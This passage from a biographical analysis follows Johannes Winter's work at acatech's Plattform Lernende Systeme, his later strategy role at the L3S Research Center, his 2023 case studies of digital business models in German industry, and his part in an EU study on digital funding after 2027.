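The platform's claim to be an independent broker deserves some scepticism. The research ministry funds the platform, appoints the steering committee and supplies one of the two chairs, while acatech supplies the other and houses the office. Such a body would find it hard to tell the ministry that its AI policy was mistaken. The companies involved also stood to gain from public support, as with Industrie 4.0.

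The members worked without pay, and the groups included people with different interests, such as union officials and employers. "Independent" is a fair description if it means that no single company or association controlled the results, but it is much less convincing if it means independent from the government.

The platform's effect is also uncertain. Publications and map entries are easy to count, but they only measure activity. After 2020 the platform added an "AI monitoring" service with twelve indicators of research, skills and practical use. They include the 766 AI patents that researchers in Germany applied for in 2019 and the 3.6 percent of employees who had AI skills or dealt with AI at work in 2021. These figures describe the whole country, and far larger programmes affect them, including the 2.9 billion euros of additional federal AI funding since 2019. A network with seven full-time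 positions could do valuable work without changing any of these indicators.

### Succession

Winter left in August 2022, and his deputy, Thomas Schmidt, had succeeded him as head of the office by May 2023 at the latest. Schmidt still runs it, with Maximilian Hösl as deputy, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Managing Office*. Hösl was a scientific officer under Winter, and three others from the 2020 staff list also remain.

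The research minister, Dorothee Bär, and acatech's president, Claudia Eckert, have chaired the steering committee since 2025 (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2025). The committee held its 17th meeting in Berlin on 22 June 2026 to discuss the government's new AI roadmap (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2026).

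## After acatech: the L3S Research Center and advice to the European Commission

Winter moved to the L3S Research Center in Hannover in 2022, according to his author biography in *Business Model Innovation in the German Industry* (Winter, 2023). Neither the biography nor L3S gives the month, but he held his acatech posts until August, so he probably started in the second half of the year. According to L3S, he is its Chief Strategy Officer, deputy managing director and a member of its extended board of directors. L3S still listed him among its researchers in July 2026, and no later change is known.

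According to the same biography, he worked at acatech from 2008 to 2014 as a scientific officer and personal adviser to its president. He therefore joined in the year of his doctorate, before Henning Kagermann's presidency began.

### L3S and the strategy post

Winter said in an undated AI Grid interview, *Strategies for the future*, that L3S works on text search, large language models, video analysis and machine learning in general. It also works on knowledge graphs, databases that record how things are related.

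L3S is one of six research institutions behind SOOFI, a project to build an open language model that meets European rules. The partners started in November 2025, aiming to build a model with about 100 billion parameters, and have since begun testing a model called Soofi S. L3S also coordinates DAISEC, one of the EU's digital innovation hubs, which help companies and public bodies adopt new technology. An advisory board of industry executives helps L3S match its research to companies' needs.

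L3S lists Winter's research subjects as the strategic management of technology and innovation, digital business models and industrial AI. AI Grid says he works to advance research and its practical use in production, mobility, medicine and education. An older version of his L3S profile also listed a high-tech incubator, SMINT @ Hannover. L3S does not describe the duties of the strategy post, but these details suggest that it mainly concerns the centre's links to business and government.

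Three professors direct L3S, and Winter is not one of them. In January 2026 one of the three, Bodo Rosenhahn, succeeded Wolfgang Nejdl as executive director (L3S, 2026). Nejdl, who had shaped the centre for more than two decades, remains a director. Winter remained Chief Strategy Officer.

### CAIMed and AI Grid

The only current project on Winter's L3S profile is CAIMed, Lower Saxony's research centre for AI and causal methods in medicine. It develops new methods and aims to help manage widespread diseases. Causal methods try to separate what causes an outcome from what merely accompanies it. For example, patients who receive a certain drug may die more often than others only because doctors give it to the sickest. A model that doesn't account for this could produce a recommendation against a drug that works.

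AI Grid calls Winter the managing director of CAIMed. The role is presumably organisational, since neither his training nor his research is medical.

He also sits on the executive board of AI Grid, a German network that supports master's and doctoral students in AI. In the interview he said he wanted to help establish Germany as a leading nation in AI research and application. He had heard that many members were unsure whether to work in science, in business or for a non-governmental organisation. He thought the network's mentors and its visits to companies and research institutions could help them decide. He also advised students to gain practical experience alongside their studies.

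### Case studies from German industry

Winter's main publication since the move is the 2023 article in the *Journal of Innovation Management*. He presented practical examples to intensify the debate on digital business models in industry. It follows on from his earlier writing on the platform economy.

The article lists L3S as his employer, but the research dates from his years at acatech. He submitted the manuscript in April 2021, and the journal accepted it in January 2023. He interviewed executives and experts in Germany between September 2015 and March 2020 as part of two acatech projects. As in his study of Polish car plants, he used a prepared guide and analysed the transcripts. He does not say how many people he interviewed.

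Winter describes how a manufacturer can move from better production to a new business model:

1. It connects its product to the internet, so that it can respond to events in real time.
2. It uses the data to make products and processes more efficient and to offer new after-sales services.
3. It sells the use of the product as a service, along with additional services.
4. It runs a digital platform or joins one that another company runs.

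Three cases illustrate parts of this path. The Plattform Lernende Systeme compiled them with partners from business and research while Winter ran its office.

In the first, the start-up incontext technologies monitors railway tracks. Devices on coaches and wagons record vibrations and where they occur. Software compares these readings with earlier data, detects and classifies defects, and shows them on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the real system. The operator can then repair small defects before they cause a failure. When few maintenance crews are available, as in a pandemic, the operator can also see which repairs are most urgent.

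The second case is an app store for factories. A typical factory has machines from several makers, each with its own software platform, so it is hard to use data across the production process. The store offers apps that can exchange data whichever platform they run on, and the factory decides which apps can access its data. Because customers will only use such a marketplace if they trust it, Adamos, a mechanical engineering alliance, runs the store as an independent joint venture.

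The third example is the software company SAP's network for large construction projects. The companies on a site use it to share tasks and problems, and the system works out how these affect schedules and costs. Algorithms to suggest alternatives were still only planned. Winter names obstacles including a lack of common standards, tight margins and construction firms' unwillingness to cooperate openly.

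All the experts Winter interviewed agreed that data were becoming an economic asset in their own right. He also concluded from the interviews that no company has all the knowledge it needs to succeed in the long term, so firms have to combine their skills. He repeats the warning from Smart Service Welt that a platform can cut a manufacturer off from its customers, but he argues that a single platform is less certain to take the whole market when the customers are businesses, because industrial products are complex and require specialist knowledge. He also notes that many pilot projects never reach productive use.

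Winter acknowledges that the results may not apply to other companies, industries or countries, but he does not discuss the article's other limits. It gives no figures for delays avoided, costs saved or revenue earned, so a reader cannot tell how well any of the three systems worked. It also includes no failed cases, although he says that pilots often stall. He counts the railway system as a new business model because it changes what the operator can promise its customers. Under a stricter definition that requires a new way of earning money, the railway system would count as better maintenance, and the app store would be the clearest example of a new business model. The interviews also ended before large language models came into wide use, so the article is a poor guide to what companies now do with AI.

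The article shows that Winter wrote about AI under his own name while he ran the platform's office. Its references include two more of his pieces from those years on turning data into value, one with S. Falk (2020) and one with J. Werne (2021). Winter also wrote in the article that platform markets tend towards monopoly and that competition law must clarify when the abuse of "data power" requires intervention.

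### Advising the Commission

Digital Europe, the EU's programme for bringing digital technology into use, ends in 2027. The European Commission's digital directorate, DG CNECT, commissioned a study of what the EU should fund from 2028 to 2034. The consultancy Technopolis Group carried it out, and the result is Izsak, Simmonds and colleagues' *Study on the EU’s critical digital capacities deployment beyond 2027* (2026). Winter took part as one of many outside experts:

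1. From December 2024 to January 2025 the Commission invited experts to apply, according to the European Commission's page on the study. It selected Winter and Daniel Kudenko, a group leader at L3S.
2. Between 24 February and 3 March 2025 the consultants held 14 focus groups, each with 15 to 25 experts, to identify the most important trends in each technology.
3. On 10 March 2025 L3S announced that Winter and Kudenko were among the 15 members of the focus group on AI and would advise the EU for six months (*Johannes Winter und Daniel Kudenko in EU-Beratungsgremium für KI berufen*, 2025).
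4. The consultants also ran a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and can revise their judgements. They planned workshops for July 2025 to check the results with policymakers and others.
5. On 24 June 2026 Technopolis Group published the final report.
6. On 27 July 2026 L3S (2026) reported that the two had contributed to it.

L3S called the focus group an advisory panel of the directorate. That sounds grander than the process Izsak and colleagues describe, in which experts supplied judgements for a consultant's report. The 14 groups had 210 to 350 places in total. The consultants also drew on five surveys, interviews and data on patents, start-ups and skills.

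### What the study found on AI

The experts in the Delphi survey expected the EU's global position in AI to be "low" in 2028, the same rating they gave blockchain, microelectronics, and next-generation internet and extended reality. Most other technologies received "medium" and none received "strong". The EU did better in patents, with 19 percent of the world's AI patent applications in 2022, behind the United States with 37 percent but slightly ahead of China with 18 percent. The two results are compatible because patents measure invention, while the experts also judged how well Europe puts technology to use.

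Izsak and colleagues see this as a central problem. In their view, Europe's research often does not match practical needs, and they ask how Europe can apply AI across the economy as well as lead in developing it. They also warn that Europe depends heavily on foreign suppliers of cloud services, AI infrastructure and chips. They count trustworthy and explainable AI, open-source development and human-robot interaction among Europe's strengths.

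They compared four ways of spending the money:

| Option | Focus | Help with deployment | New infrastructure | Networks and skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | technologies that many industries can use | high | low | medium |
| Resilience | areas where Europe depends on foreign suppliers | medium to low | high | medium to low |
| AI Continent | AI and the technologies closest to it | high | high | medium |
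| Stakeholder priorities | whatever those consulted ranked highest | high | medium | low |

The "AI Continent" option takes its name from an EU action plan of April 2025. It would give AI a third of the budget, and data technology and supercomputing a tenth each. Quantum technology, photonics and blockchain would receive 1 percent each. Some of the money would go to "gigafactories", very large computing centres that cost 3 to 5 billion euros each. The EU would also extend its test centres to fields such as energy and transport. Small companies use these centres to try out AI products in realistic conditions.

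Izsak and colleagues expect this option to bring large gains in productivity but only modest reductions in dependence. If European companies adopt AI faster than European suppliers can grow, they may buy more of it from abroad. Smaller member states might also gain little from giant computing centres. The consultants expect the best choice to be a mixture of the four options. They say their list of priority AI technologies, which includes foundation models and AI agents, will probably look rather different by 2028.

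### Winter's contribution

None of these findings can be traced to Winter, because the credits name only Technopolis staff and Izsak and colleagues report the experts' judgements as group results. The Commission states that the report reflects its authors' views and not an official position. L3S says the study will help to shape future EU investment, which is a reasonable hope, but the EU has no obligation to follow the study.

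L3S also has an interest in the outcome. DAISEC, the hub it coordinates, has EU funding until 2028, and Izsak and colleagues consider such hubs well placed to advise organisations that buy AI rather than develop it. Kudenko said openly in 2025 that L3S could use the consultation to prepare its partners and customers for coming European AI trends. There is no sign that either man pressed for the hubs, and it would be hard to find a panel of AI experts with no stake in AI funding. Still, researchers are unlikely to argue for less AI funding when their institute receives it.

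Winter's only known public comment on the study is a short statement that L3S published in German in July 2026. "Europe's digital future depends on turning technological excellence into concrete applications," he said. He added that strategic investment could strengthen networks of innovators, encourage science and business to work together, and speed up the use of trustworthy digital technology.

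The statement matches the consultants' diagnosis and his own earlier observation about pilot projects that never reach productive use. But he did not say which of the four options he preferred, or what the EU should give up to pay for it.
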